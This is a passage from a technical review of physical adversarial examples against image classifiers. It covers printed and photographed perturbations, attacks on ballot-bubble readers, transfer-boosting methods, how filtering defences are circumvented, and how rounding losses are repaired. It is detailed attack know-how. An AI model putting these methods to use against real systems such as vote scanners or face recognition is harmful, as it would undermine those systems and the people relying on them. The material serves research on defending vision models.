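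Jan, Messou and colleagues (2019), in *Connecting the Digital and Physical World*, objected that the experiment covered only untargeted attacks, which are easier. The least-likely-class method does aim at a particular class, but the tables record only whether the network gave the true label, not how often it gave the one the attacker wanted.

The experiment used one printer, one phone and one network, and a different phone might have given different results. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (Phan, Mannan and Heide, 2021) compared four image processors, which turn a camera's raw sensor data into a colour picture. The researchers computed perturbations for one processor, added them to the raw data, and ran the result through all four. The attacks succeeded on 93.5% to 98.2% of images with the intended processor. With a different one, they usually changed the classification of only 15% to 40%,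 even though the classifier had the same design. However, one pair of simple processors shared most of their failures.

### Ballots in 2025 and 2026

The largest repetitions involve paper ballots. A model decides whether a voter has filled in each bubble, and an attacker who controls the ballot printer adds faint noise to blank bubbles so that the model reads them as votes. The researchers trained their own models and did not attack any system used in US elections. They used a scanner instead of a phone, which removes changes in angle and lighting. But a black-and-white laser printer can't print grey. It imitates grey with patterns of black dots, known as dithering, which badly disrupts a perturbation made of slight changes in shade. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) points out that the 2016 experiment did not consider dithering.

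*Busting the Paper Ballot* tested six models on 500 blank bubbles each, using Auto-PGD, the adaptive version of PGD in AutoAttack. At ε = 16, all six models misread every bubble when they received the altered files directly. After printing and scanning, the results ran from total failure to no failures at all:

| Model | Bubbles misread, digital | Bubbles misread, printed and scanned |
|---|---|---|
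| SVM (a simple linear model) | 100% | 100% |
| CaiT (a transformer) | 100% | 86.4% |
| Twins (a transformer) | 100% | 15.6% |
| ResNet-20 | 100% | 3.8% |
| VGG-16 | 100% | 0% |
| SimpleCNN | 100% | 0% |

With the same printer, scanner and perturbation limit, whether the attack worked depended on the model. Digital tests did not predict which model would be more vulnerable on paper. In digital form, ResNet-20 failed completely at ε = 4 and CaiT withstood even ε = 8, but CaiT was by far the more vulnerable of the two when the images were printed.

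Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, printed and scanned 144,000 altered bubbles. They tested four models against six attacks at six strengths each, using 1,000 bubbles for each combination, half blank and half filled. A panel of six election security experts judged which strengths were invisible on paper and chose ε = 16 for the per-pixel limit. At that setting, VGG-16 and ResNet-20 had 0% accuracy digitally and 100% after printing and scanning. CaiT and the SVM had 50% accuracy digitally and 54.0% and 58.3% on paper, so printing and scanning weakened the attack only slightly against them.

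Printing reversed the ranking of two attacks on VGG-16, as in the 2016 results. In digital form, the per-pixel attack reduced accuracy to 0%, while a second attack, which limited the sum of all the changes, reduced it to 50%. After printing, the per-pixel attack had no effect and the second reduced accuracy to 70.8%, so an attacker who relied on digital results alone would have chosen the wrong one. The second attack was the most effective when printed against three of the four models.

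In both ballot experiments, unlike the 2016 one, the researchers passed every scan through a second neural network, trained to remove printing noise, before classifying it. The models needed this step to read ordinary printed bubbles reliably, but the attacks did not account for it. It may have removed some perturbations that had survived printing.

### Patches from a professional printer

Adversarial patches can lose most of their effect when printed, even on an expensive printer. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) computed patches to hide five objects, including a car, a stop sign and a cup, from two object detectors. They printed the patches on a professional machine that costs about $35,000. The detectors' average confidence in the objects was 0.97 without a patch, 0.66 with a digital patch and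 0.90 with a printed one. The printed patches reduced confidence less than a quarter as much as the digital ones, even though a patch can change its pixels far more than an attack with a small ε can.

In photos of three patches taken with an iPhone 16 and two other cameras, 99% of the pixels differed from the digital version. That figure makes the change seem larger than it was, because a change of one level counts as a difference. Even between photos of an unchanged scene taken 30 seconds apart, 78% of the pixels differed.

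### A lower bound

Kurakin and colleagues called their success rate a lower bound on what a more specialised attack could achieve. They had computed each perturbation for Inception v3 alone, but the full system also included the printer, the phone and the cropping software. An attacker who accounts for the whole system can still use the same attack if nothing works better, so that attacker's best result can't be worse. The bound applies only to similar conditions, and the success rate could fall below it with a different printer or a steep viewing angle.

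Later work by Jan and colleagues supports the claim. They also used Inception v3 and 102 images, with a Canon printer and an iPhone 6s, and trained a neural network to imitate how printing and photographing change a picture. Attacks that used this network beat BIM by a large margin.

Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, followed the 2016 procedure most closely, using a Canon colour laser printer, an iPhone 13 Pro and a ResNet-50 classifier. At each step of the attack, they printed the current image, photographed it and computed the gradient with respect to the photo's pixels. They then used the signs of that gradient to change the digital image, as though the photo were an exact copy. The signs are usually right because, if the photo is cropped in alignment with the file, making a pixel brighter in the file also makes the matching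 spot in the photo brighter.

The test used only six images, and ResNet-50 classified five of the originals correctly, both as files and as photos. The table shows how many photos of the altered versions it classified correctly.

| Attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast method, computed digitally | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Fast method, with photos in the attack | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
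| PGD, computed digitally | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| PGD, with photos in the attack | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the attack included photos, PGD needed only ε = 4 to fool the network on all six images. Six images are too few to estimate a success rate or to check whether the fast method survives photography better than PGD. Xu and colleagues also used the same printer and phone to compute and test the attack, but an attacker may not have access to the victim's camera.

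The perturbations that worked best when printed and photographed were poor digital attacks. When Xu and colleagues fed the files of the PGD images made with photos at ε = 4, 8 and 16 directly to the network, it classified three of the six correctly at each ε. It classified none correctly when the images were printed and photographed, so a test with digital input alone would have made this attack look weaker than it was.

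## Why do iterated perturbations lose more in the camera?

In the 2016 photographs, the Basic Iterative Method (BIM) lost much more of its effect than the fast method. Kurakin and colleagues attributed this to BIM's subtler perturbations. "Subtler" could mean finer in detail, smaller in size or more delicately balanced, and a camera affects each of these differently.

### How a camera treats fine detail

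Suppose an attacker takes a plain grey image, raises every odd column of pixels by 8 levels and lowers every even column by 8, making the finest stripes the image can hold. An office printer replaces any colour it can't print with a similar one it can, so some of the 16-level difference may disappear on paper.

The lens then spreads each point of light over its neighbours. If one-pixel columns are alternately raised and lowered by 8, and the blur gives each pixel half of its own value plus a quarter of the value on each side, a raised column becomes 8/2 − 8/4 − 8/4 = 0 and the stripes vanish. Stripes eight pixels wide mostly survive the same blur, because only the columns beside an edge change, from 8 to 4. Fine stripes also survive better in a close-up, where one printed pixel may cover several pixels of the photo and the blur then only softens its edges.

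Next, the sensor adds noise. *ISPCloak* (2026) divides it into shot noise, which depends on the amount of light, and read noise, which doesn't. Shot noise occurs because photons arrive at random. If a sensor element collects 10,000 photons, the count varies by about 100, or 1%, from one exposure to the next, while a count of 100 varies by 10%. The noise lays a random pattern over the stripes but doesn't remove them.

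The camera then estimates the two colours that each sensor element didn't measure. This step, called demosaicing, can erase a pattern or replace it with a different one. In the most common layout, for example, red and blue elements sit in alternate columns. If the stripes are exactly one element wide, every red element may fall on a brightened stripe and every blue element on a darkened one. The camera fills the gaps with too much red and too little blue, so the grey stripes come out as a faint reddish tint.

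Denoising flattens small, rapid variations and is designed to keep strong edges. Stripes of 8 levels look much like noise, so denoising tends to flatten them. The camera also multiplies each colour by a constant to correct for the lighting, and applies a curve that brightens dark areas. These adjustments change the size of a perturbation but not whether it raises or lowers a pixel's value. With a typical curve (an exponent of 1/2.2), one level in the raw data becomes about 2.7 levels at a dark value of 10 and 0.5 at a bright value of 200.

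JPEG compression describes each block of 8 by 8 pixels as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, from coarse to fine, and rounds the amount of each pattern to a multiple of a fixed step. The steps are larger for fine patterns because people notice errors in fine detail less. At quality 75, the standard steps for brightness range from 5 for some coarse patterns to 61 for some fine ones. An irregular perturbation of 8 levels changes each amount by roughly 8. That can shift the amount of a coarse pattern by a step or two, but the amounts of the finest patterns still round to zero if the block has little fine detail of its own.

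Resizing comes last. If the software averages groups of pixels, resizing blurs the image. Some methods read a few pixels and skip the rest, so an attacker who controls the file can alter those few and leave the others unchanged. *Adversarial RAW* (2022) extends this trick to raw sensor data, where the changes must still work after both the camera's processing and the resizing.

### Tests on 1,000 images

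Kurakin and colleagues also tested several of these effects separately, in software instead of with a printer and phone. They applied each transformation to adversarial versions of 1,000 ImageNet images at ε = 16. They used the same images for every attack, which removed one source of noise present in the photo experiment.

Changing the brightness or contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the examples from the fast method and BIM, and fewer than 20% of those from the least-likely-class method. A brightness change adds the same amount to every pixel, and a contrast change multiplies the differences between pixels by the same factor, so both largely preserve the pattern of values the attack raised and lowered.

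Blur, noise and JPEG compression did far more damage, destroying as many as 80–90% of the examples from iterative methods, though no transformation destroyed every example. As in the photographs, examples from the fast method were the most robust and those from the least-likely-class method were the most fragile.

Lost detail alone does not easily explain the result for noise, because random noise, unlike blur and JPEG compression, adds to the image without removing fine patterns.

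### Lost detail, a nearby boundary or too close a fit

The two-pixel example shows how filtering can cancel BIM's advantage. BIM changed the pixels by (−2, 4), which raised the loss by J = 14. If the two pixels start with equal values and blur averages them, the change becomes (1, 1) and J falls to 2. Blur doesn't alter the fast method's change of (4, 4), because both pixels changed by the same amount, but that change lowers the loss (J = −4) with or without blur. After blurring, BIM does no better than the smallest fast step, of size 1, which gives J = 2 in both cases.

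There is good evidence that filtering matters in real images. In *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples*, Aydemir, Temizel and Taşkaya Temizel (2018) note that both formats suppress fine detail, and found that both reduce adversarial noise. In *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) tested whether any disturbance of the same size would work as well as JPEG compression. The fast method at ε = 1 cut a network's accuracy on ImageNet from 58% to 23%, and JPEG compression raised it to 48%. When they instead shuffled the pixel changes made by the compression into random positions and added those to the attacked images, accuracy fell to 7%.

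The shuffling test shows that JPEG's particular changes matter, but it involved only the fast method, so it can't explain why BIM loses more. The best evidence for that is the appearance of the perturbations. Kurakin and colleagues observed that iterative methods produce finer patterns and don't always push pixels to the limit. The fast method moves almost every value by the full ε, while under BIM a value whose slope keeps changing sign can end up anywhere within the limit. BIM's perturbation is therefore smaller overall, and the camera has less to remove.

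An adversarial example may also fail because it has only just crossed the decision boundary, where the model switches from one label to another. This explanation is consistent with results for DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label. *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (2017) reports that JPEG compression easily removes DeepFool's perturbations. In its tests on small photographs and traffic signs, the steepest drop in attack success came from compression at quality 100, which barely alters an image.

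A nearby boundary is a weaker explanation for BIM, which runs for a fixed number of steps and doesn't stop when the label changes. If closeness to the boundary were the problem, the prefiltered images, which the network misclassified with high confidence, should have survived the camera more often than other images, but with BIM they survived less often. High confidence doesn't rule out a nearby boundary, however, because a model's output can change sharply over a short distance.

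Kurakin and colleagues instead attributed the loss to the close fit between pixel values, which they called "co-adaptation". The two-pixel example shows a simple version of this. At (−2, 4), the first change alone would give J = −2 and the second alone would give 8, for a total of 6. Together they give 14, so 8 of the 14 comes from the combination, and disturbing one pixel also reduces what the other contributes.

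*Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) calls these joint effects interactions and proves that a multi-step attack produces larger ones than a single-step attack with the same total step size. The proof approximates a multi-step attack as one with infinitely many tiny steps. It does not directly address cameras, but larger interactions would explain why random noise can ruin an iterative perturbation without filtering out any part of it.

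The 2016 tests can't show whether BIM's perturbations lose more because the camera misses fine detail or because they are fitted too closely to the digital input, since BIM's perturbations were finer, smaller and more closely fitted than the one-step ones. A cleaner experiment would compare one-step and iterative perturbations of equal size and coarseness.

### The same weakness between models

Iterative attacks also lose more when the altered images are given to a different model instead of passed through a camera. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues computed adversarial examples for one Inception v3 network and tested them on others. The transfer rate below counts only examples that fooled the first network. The error rate covers all the altered images, including any that the second network would have misclassified without the alteration. All figures are for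 ε = 16.

| | Fast method | BIM | Least-likely-class method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer rate, second Inception v3 | 56% | 46% | 13% |
| Transfer rate, Inception v4 | 47% | 33% | 9% |
| Error rate, second Inception v3 | 52% | 51% | 32% |

The two Inception v3 networks differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training images, yet just 13% of the least-likely-class examples carried over from one to the other. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative methods overfit, meaning they exploit details of one network's weights that other networks don't share.

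BIM does better in the bottom row. It fooled the first network more often than the fast method did, so it had more examples to transfer. As a result, the two attacks caused almost the same number of errors on the second network. The least-likely-class method's 32% is only about 10 percentage points above Inception v3's error rate on unaltered images, which is about 22%.

Within two years, researchers had largely removed the disadvantage. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, changed BIM so that each step depends on earlier gradients as well as the current one:

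gₙ₊₁ = μ · gₙ + ∇J(Xₙ, y) / ‖∇J(Xₙ, y)‖₁

Xₙ₊₁ = Clip{Xₙ + α · sign(gₙ₊₁)}

Dividing by ‖∇J‖₁, the sum of the gradient's absolute values, stops one steep gradient from outweighing the rest. μ sets how much of the past gradients to keep. At μ = 0 the method is BIM, and at μ = 1, which worked best, it adds up all the gradients so far. Accumulating gradients makes the perturbation change direction less from step to step. Dong and colleagues argue that this carries it past small pockets of high loss found in one model but not in others.

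With adversarial examples computed for Inception v3 at ε = 16, the fast method fooled Inception v4 on 28.2% of images, BIM on 22.8% and the momentum method on 48.8%. As the number of steps increased from 1 to 10, BIM's success on other models gradually fell, while the momentum method's stayed high.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, took a different approach. Before computing each gradient, their attack has a 50% chance of resizing the image by a random amount and adding a black border of random width. A perturbation that relies on exact pixel positions makes little progress under these conditions. They kept the step size and number of steps from the 2016 paper, set ε to 15 and used 5,000 images. The attacker had access only to Inception v3:

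| Attack | Inception v3 | Inception v4 | ResNet-152 | Inception v3 with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast method | 64.6% | 23.5% | 21.7% | 8.0% |
| BIM | 99.9% | 14.8% | 8.9% | 3.3% |
| BIM with input diversity | 99.9% | 35.5% | 21.4% | 5.5% |
| BIM with momentum | 99.9% | 36.6% | 27.5% | 8.9% |
| BIM with both | 99.9% | 63.9% | 47.9% | 14.3% |

With both changes, BIM fooled Inception v4 more than four times as often as before and remained just as effective on the original network. It still transferred poorly to the network trained on adversarial examples made for several models.

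Another experiment by Dong and colleagues shows that repeated steps don't in themselves harm transfer. They attacked three networks at once by averaging the networks' scores, then tested the images on a fourth, Inception v3. The fast method fooled it on 45.7% of images, plain BIM on 72.1% and the momentum method on 87.9%. BIM had transferred poorly before because it took all its steps against a single model.

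*Looking From the Future* (2024) lists several later refinements of BIM that change how it computes or combines gradients. Dong, Xie and their colleagues tested only digital files, so their results don't show how much momentum or input diversity would help a printed image.

### Compression and filtering as defences

Dziugaite and colleagues found that JPEG-compressing every image before classifying it defends only against very small perturbations. At ε = 5, compression raised accuracy from 11% to 26%, and at ε = 10 from 9% to 17%, compared with 58% on clean images. Heavier compression doesn't solve the problem, because *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* found that beyond a certain point, compression itself causes misclassifications.

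Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, compared five defences on ImageNet:

- cropping, which averages the model's predictions over 30 random crops
- bit-depth reduction, which leaves each value only 3 bits
- JPEG compression at quality 75
- total variance minimisation, which discards a random half of the pixel values and fills in the smoothest image that fits the rest
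- quilting, which rebuilds the image from small patches of clean photographs.

In Guo and colleagues' first tests, the attacker had the network but didn't know about the defence. The network classified 40% to 60% of attacked images correctly with cropping, and 30% to 40% with variance minimisation or quilting, against a best possible 76%. Guo and colleagues then retrained the network on transformed images, and quilting stopped 80% to 90% of attacks made using the old network. When the attacker had the retrained network, accuracy was up to 50% with cropping, variance minimisation or quilting, but JPEG and bit-depth reduction were weak defences.

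Guo and colleagues thought that variance minimisation and quilting would be hard to circumvent. Both involve random choices, and neither gives the attacker a usable gradient. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, circumvented them anyway. If g is the transformation and f is the model, a good defence keeps g(x) close to x, because otherwise it would spoil clean images as well. The attacker can therefore run the image through the real transformation, compute the model's gradient at the result, and apply it to the original as though g had changed nothing:

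∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(z), with z = g(x)

The approximation is slightly wrong at each step, but over many steps the errors matter less. Xu and colleagues later used the same idea with a real printer and phone in place of g. Athalye and colleagues handled randomness by averaging the gradient over many random versions of the transformation. Attackers also use this technique for changes of viewpoint.

With the strongest of the five defences, accuracy dropped to 0% even at the smallest perturbation limit Guo and colleagues had considered. The attack also produced the attacker's chosen label every time. Athalye and colleagues also reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0% for a defence based on random resizing and padding, the operations that Xie's group later used to improve attacks.

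A filter can still limit what an attacker achieves. In the two-pixel example, averaging caps J at 2.25, whatever changes the attacker chooses. But a real image has many thousands of values, and a filter that leaves the picture recognisable also lets through many coarse patterns. Athalye and colleagues concede that quilting may be stronger against an attacker who doesn't know exactly how the defender applies it.

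Filtering is still used as a defence. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) lists median blurring, bit-depth reduction and random resizing among the methods for protecting driving systems. Median blurring replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. Guo and colleagues had earlier judged it probably weak, because an attacker can compute gradients through it.

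Recent attacks often survive ordinary filtering. *AEGIS* (2025) perturbs 3D face avatars so that recognition software no longer matches them to the person. With the weaker of its two variants, the software matched only 3.33% of faces after a median filter, a second smoothing filter and JPEG compression. A heavier combination, which included a neural network for restoring faces, raised this to 15%. *BadWorld* (2026) attacks models that generate video of a scene from a starting image. Its perturbations raised a score for inconsistency between views from 0.151 to 0.266, and light noise reduced the score only to 0.255. JPEG compression and denoising weakened the attack further but didn't stop it, though this test used only ten images.

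*Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) found a similar pattern in detectors of AI-generated images. JPEG compression at quality 90 helped the detectors slightly, but stronger compression hurt them more than it helped.

Some people perturb the photos they post online to keep face-recognition software from identifying them. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), a survey of such methods, explains that recompression and face-restoration software erase simple pixel noise. Newer methods therefore put the perturbation into bands of coarser or otherwise more resilient detail. We would expect this if filtering causes much of the loss.

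### Attacks through a camera's image processor

A camera's image processor looks like a harder obstacle than JPEG. Manufacturers keep its workings secret. *All You Need is RAW* (2021), which proposes camera processing as a defence, notes that the processor's modules are not differentiable, so the attacker can't compute a gradient through them.

Phan and colleagues got around this by training a neural network to imitate each of the two commercial chips they compared, the ARM Mali C71 and the Movidius Myriad 2. The first imitations produced convincing pictures, but their gradients often pointed the attack in the wrong direction. The researchers therefore used each imitation to create perturbed images, ran those through the real chip and retrained the imitation on the results, which raised the attack's success rate.

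The other two processors Phan and colleagues tested were much simpler. One only demosaiced the raw data, while the other also applied a filter that smooths weak variations and keeps strong edges. Perturbations computed for the processor with the filter also changed the classification on 94.3% of images when the filter was removed, but those computed without the filter worked on only 40.4% of images once it was added. An iterative attack can apparently find patterns that survive smoothing, but it does so much less often when the smoothing is left out of the calculation.

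Phan and colleagues then designed the attack to cause errors with one processor and leave the others' results unchanged. Their version for the Movidius chip succeeded on 92.2% of images. The same altered data changed the label on 4.3% of images with the ARM chip and on none with the two simple processors. A safety test using a camera with a different processor could therefore miss such an attack.

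A real attacker would need access to the inside of the camera to alter raw data like this. Only the researchers' lens attack sent the perturbation through the optics. They displayed altered images on a monitor, photographed them with a camera on a tripod, and trained the imitation on the whole path from screen to finished picture. The attack succeeded on about 90% of images with the intended lens but carried over to a second lens less than 10% of the time.

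The lens attack needed a larger perturbation limit, 0.08 of the pixel range or about 20 levels, to make up for what the pattern would lose on the way to the sensor. Phan and colleagues noticed that the perturbations for each lens were concentrated at particular scales of detail, and concluded that the attack was exploiting the frequencies that each lens transmits. The result shows that an attack can still work despite a camera's blur if it accounts for that blur, although a fixed camera facing a flat, bright screen is about the easiest physical setting.

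*ISPCloak* describes two directions that attackers have taken since. Some try to exploit the quirks of one camera, as Phan and colleagues did. Others include a simulated image processor when they compute a projected pattern or printed patch, so that it survives a real camera's processing.

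## Does rounding to whole pixel values remove a perturbation?

An ordinary image file stores each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Most attacks compute with real numbers, so an attack might raise a value of 200 to 200.4. Saving the image rounds the value back to 200, which removes the change.

Researchers often skip rounding. Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020), in *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?*, looked at 25 papers on adversarial attacks from two computer vision conferences and found that 88% produced arrays of real numbers instead of images. They think this misjudges what an attacker can do. Attackers can feed any numbers into their own copy of a neural network, but to fool the software that tags pictures on a social network, they have to upload a file that the site can read. They remark that the simplest defence against most of these attacks would be to check whether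 the input contains only whole numbers.

An attacker who has broken into the software can avoid rounding by altering the input values just before they enter the network. Other attackers have to deliver the perturbation through an image file or a camera.

### The size of the rounding error

If a pixel starts at a whole-number value, rounding removes any change smaller than half a level. It enlarges a change of 0.6 to 1, because a pixel moved from 200 to 200.6 rounds to 201. The fast method changes every value by ε, so rounding removes the whole perturbation when ε is below 0.5 and nearly doubles it when ε is just above 0.5.

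If a perturbation changes pixel values by several levels or more, the rounding error is about equally likely to fall anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5. Its mean square is then 1/12, so the typical error is about 0.29 levels. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, the input size of Inception v3, has 268,203 values, so the total rounding error has a length of √(268,203 ÷ 12), or about 150 levels. A perturbation that moves every value by ε = 16 has a length of 16 × √268,203, or about 8,290 levels. The rounding error is less than 2% as long and its direction is random, so it hardly affects the attack.

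The estimate of 150 levels fails for very small perturbations. If every value changes by less than half a level, rounding restores the original image, and the rounding error is the perturbation with its sign reversed. Bonnet and colleagues modeled the intermediate cases for a perturbation in a random direction. The table applies their model to an image of the same size, with the typical change measured as a root mean square.

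| Typical change per value | Length before rounding | Values that still differ from the original | Length after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 levels | 52 | almost none | about 0 |
| 0.2 levels | 104 | 1.2% | 58 |
| 0.3 levels | 155 | 9.6% | 160 |
| 0.5 levels | 259 | 32% | 295 |

Rounding shortens a perturbation when the typical change is below about 0.28 levels and lengthens it when the change is larger. A perturbation can therefore be longer after rounding and still fail, because rounding has returned most pixel values to their originals.

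### Whole-number steps

Rounding does not change perturbations from the original Basic Iterative Method, because its steps of 1 and whole-number ε keep every pixel value a whole number. The loss of adversarial effect in the 2016 photograph experiment must have come from later stages, such as printing and optics.

In *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019) reviewed 35 methods for finding adversarial examples. They classed only BIM as working in whole numbers throughout, and judged that rounding could affect 29 of the others. In 23 of those 29, the attacker had no setting that would easily prevent rounding from affecting the result. PGD is one example, since its random start adds a fraction to each pixel value.

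They then ran 20 published attack tools with their default settings and checked the results before and after rounding. The ImageNet tests used 100 photographs, each from a different class, that four standard networks all classified correctly. Rounding reduced the success of 14 tools, and eight of them lost more than half of their successes. The table gives some of the ImageNet results. The tools attacked different networks, so comparisons between the two columns are more meaningful than comparisons between rows.

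| Attack | Success with real numbers | Success after rounding |
|---|---|---|
| BIM | 100% | 100% |
| BIM with momentum | 100% | 100% |
| GenAttack (a genetic algorithm) | 100% | 91% |
| L-BFGS (the attack from 2013) | 100% | 77% |
| NES-PGD (PGD with estimated gradients) | 100% | 53% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 23% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 10% |

Small software settings can greatly change how many successful attacks survive rounding. The fast method's default ε in these tests was 0.3 of the pixel range, or 76.5 levels, and rounding undid a few of its successes. When Bu and colleagues changed ε to 76 levels, rounding undid none. They also ran BIM in Foolbox, a popular collection of attack software. After a successful attack, Foolbox by default searches between the original image and the altered one for the point where the label changes. Rounding undid none of BIM's successes with this search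 off, but 90% of them with it on.

### Why the smallest perturbations suffer most

BIM tries to do as much damage as it can within a fixed limit. The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest perturbation that works, by minimising a sum of two terms:

‖δ‖² + c · F(X + δ)

Here ‖δ‖ is the length of the perturbation, and c sets the balance between the terms. In the basic version, F is a penalty that falls to zero as soon as the model gives a wrong label. Only the first term then remains, and minimizing it moves the image back towards the original. The attack therefore ends just past the decision boundary, with most of its changes well below one level.

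According to Bu and colleagues, Carlini and Wagner expected rounding to degrade their results only slightly, based on tests with handwritten digits. They also proposed a repair that searches nearby whole-number images by changing one pixel value at a time. Bu and colleagues tried it on digits and found that it restored many of the attacks that rounding had broken, without enlarging the perturbations. However, the repair is hard to use in a black-box attack because it often needs the network's gradients. Requiring the wrong label's score to exceed the others by a margin also helped, but it made the perturbation larger.

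Rounding can undo a perturbation because the perturbation is small or because it only just crosses the decision boundary. Four photographs in the paper by Bonnet and colleagues help separate these two causes. They attacked two versions of the network ResNet-50 with a form of PGD that limits the perturbation's overall length, looking for the smallest perturbation that would work. On the ordinary version, the typical change after rounding was only 0.23 to 0.33 levels, and all four attacks failed. The adversarially trained version needed typical changes of 7 to 12 levels, which are much larger than the rounding error of 0.29 levels. Rounding still undid three of the four attacks, probably because each perturbation had only just crossed the boundary.

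Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of rounding on 1,000 ImageNet images. They counted an attack as a success only if the perturbation's length was at most 1 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, or 255 levels in total. Without rounding, the length-limited PGD succeeded on 61% of images and Carlini–Wagner on 23%. With rounding, neither succeeded on any. Carlini–Wagner's success rate was low even without rounding because they allowed it only 100 steps, far fewer than it normally takes.

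### Rounding in the attacker's favour

An attack can account for rounding while it runs. Zhang and colleagues designed one that crosses the boundary and then moves along it to find a point closer to the original image. When they rounded only at the end, the successful perturbations had an average length of 365 levels. Rounding after each of the 100 steps cut this to 82, because later steps could make up for earlier errors. Very short steps often rounded back to where they had started, and adjusting the length of each step to prevent this reduced the average to 71 levels.

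Without rounding, the same attack needed only 41 levels. Rounding to whole numbers therefore made the attacker's smallest perturbation about 75% longer, at 71 levels. The attack still succeeded on every image, and 71 levels spread over 268,203 values is far too little to see.

Bonnet and colleagues found a way to repair an image after any attack has finished. A value of 200.4 can become either 200 or 201, and each choice affects both the size of the perturbation and the model's output. Their method works as follows:

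1. Compute the gradient at the attacked image, to see which choice helps the attack at each pixel value.
2. Where the choice that helps the attack is also the one closer to the original image, take it.
3. Rank the remaining values by how much the helpful choice would enlarge the perturbation for each unit of benefit to the attack.
4. Accept the helpful choice for the best-ranked values, using a binary search to find how few are enough to fool the network.

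The last step took at most 18 runs of the network per image. On ResNet-18, ordinary rounding ruined every attack tested, while this method preserved almost all of their success. At a typical change of 0.4 levels, the fast method even fooled the network about 10 percentage points more often after this rounding than with unrounded values, presumably because the second gradient corrected some of its errors. With whole-number values, the elaborate attacks were only slightly better than the fast method on this network.

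Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DMS*, proposed a simpler version. They round every value in the direction that helps the attack, without considering how much this enlarges the perturbation. Bonnet and colleagues had already considered this rule as an extreme case of their own. If the attack then fails, Zhu and colleagues estimate which pixels matter most to the model and move some of them up or down by one more level. The table shows success rates on ImageNet images. "Truncating" means dropping the fraction, so 200.9 becomes 200.

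| Attack and network | Nearest whole number | Truncating | Rounding by gradient | With the extra step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, Inception v3 | 24.6% | 82.0% | 96.3% | 97.6% |
| Carlini–Wagner, ResNet-50 | 27.2% | 79.0% | 96.5% | 98.1% |
| Carlini–Wagner, VGG-16 | 33.7% | 75.3% | 92.7% | 95.5% |
| BIM, Inception v3 | 86.2% | 90.9% | 100% | 100% |
| BIM, ResNet-50 | 87.8% | 89.6% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
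| BIM, VGG-16 | 90.8% | 89.0% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

Some BIM attacks fail after rounding, probably because Zhu and colleagues used steps of 0.01 of the pixel range, or 2.55 levels. BIM's original steps of 1 level would have avoided the problem.

Truncating pixel values is cruder than rounding them to the nearest whole number, but it preserves the Carlini–Wagner attack much better, probably because it magnifies half of the pattern. If the attack lowers a pixel from 200 to 199.9, truncation gives 199, so a change of 0.1 becomes a full level. If the attack raises the pixel to 200.1, truncation returns it to 200. Rounding to the nearest whole number removes both changes.

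Rounding matters much less when the attacker makes an image for one network and uses it on another. Zhu and colleagues computed BIM images for Inception v3 and tried them on eight other networks, where the average success rate was 17.4% with ordinary rounding and 18.2% with their method. An image just past one network's decision boundary is rarely just past another's, so a small rounding error seldom changes whether the attack succeeds.

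An attacker can also search among whole-number images from the start. Bu and colleagues built a black-box attack that tries random whole-number perturbations and uses the model's output probabilities to keep the best few. It then narrows the range for some pixel values, moving away from the worst perturbations, and repeats. In one example with ε = 20, it took 388 rounds to get a flamingo classified as a "hook". The attack succeeded on close to 100% of images, both with and without a chosen target. Restricting images to whole numbers therefore hinders some attacks but gives the model little protection.

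### Rounding in a camera

Rounding can affect a printed adversarial example, although Bu and colleagues state that it doesn't affect examples that are printed or displayed on a screen. The attacker usually prints from an image file, so a change of less than half a level can disappear before it reaches the paper. The camera also rounds, but its rounding does much less harm to the perturbation.

The half-level rule assumes that the original value is a whole number, but the light reaching a sensor can fall anywhere between two levels. Suppose a camera photographs a plain grey wall. Because of noise, its readings before rounding might be 199.8, 200.1, 200.45 and so on. If a perturbation brightens the wall by 0.25 levels, about a quarter of the readings cross a rounding threshold and come out a full level higher, while the rest don't change, so the average increase is still about 0.25. A model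 that adds up many pixel values still receives most of the effect, but as scattered dots instead of an even tint.

### Fewer colour levels as a defence

If rounding to 256 levels removes changes smaller than half a level, a defender might remove larger ones by rounding every incoming image to fewer levels before the model classifies it. Guo and colleagues tested 3 bits per value, which leaves eight levels about 36 apart: 0, 36, 73, 109, 146, 182, 219 and 255. An attacker with ε = 16 can't change the rounded value of a pixel that starts at 182, because every value from 166 to 198 rounds to 182.

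A pixel value of 200, by contrast, rounds to 182, but if the attacker raises it by 1, it rounds to 219, so the defence turns a change of 1 level into a change of 37. In a photograph with values spread evenly over the range, a push of 16 levels moves about 44% of them over a threshold. Each of those changes by about 36 levels, so the average change is still 16. As with the grey wall, rounding breaks up the perturbation without reducing its average effect. An attacker who knows the thresholds can get a larger effect by concentrating on the values next to them.

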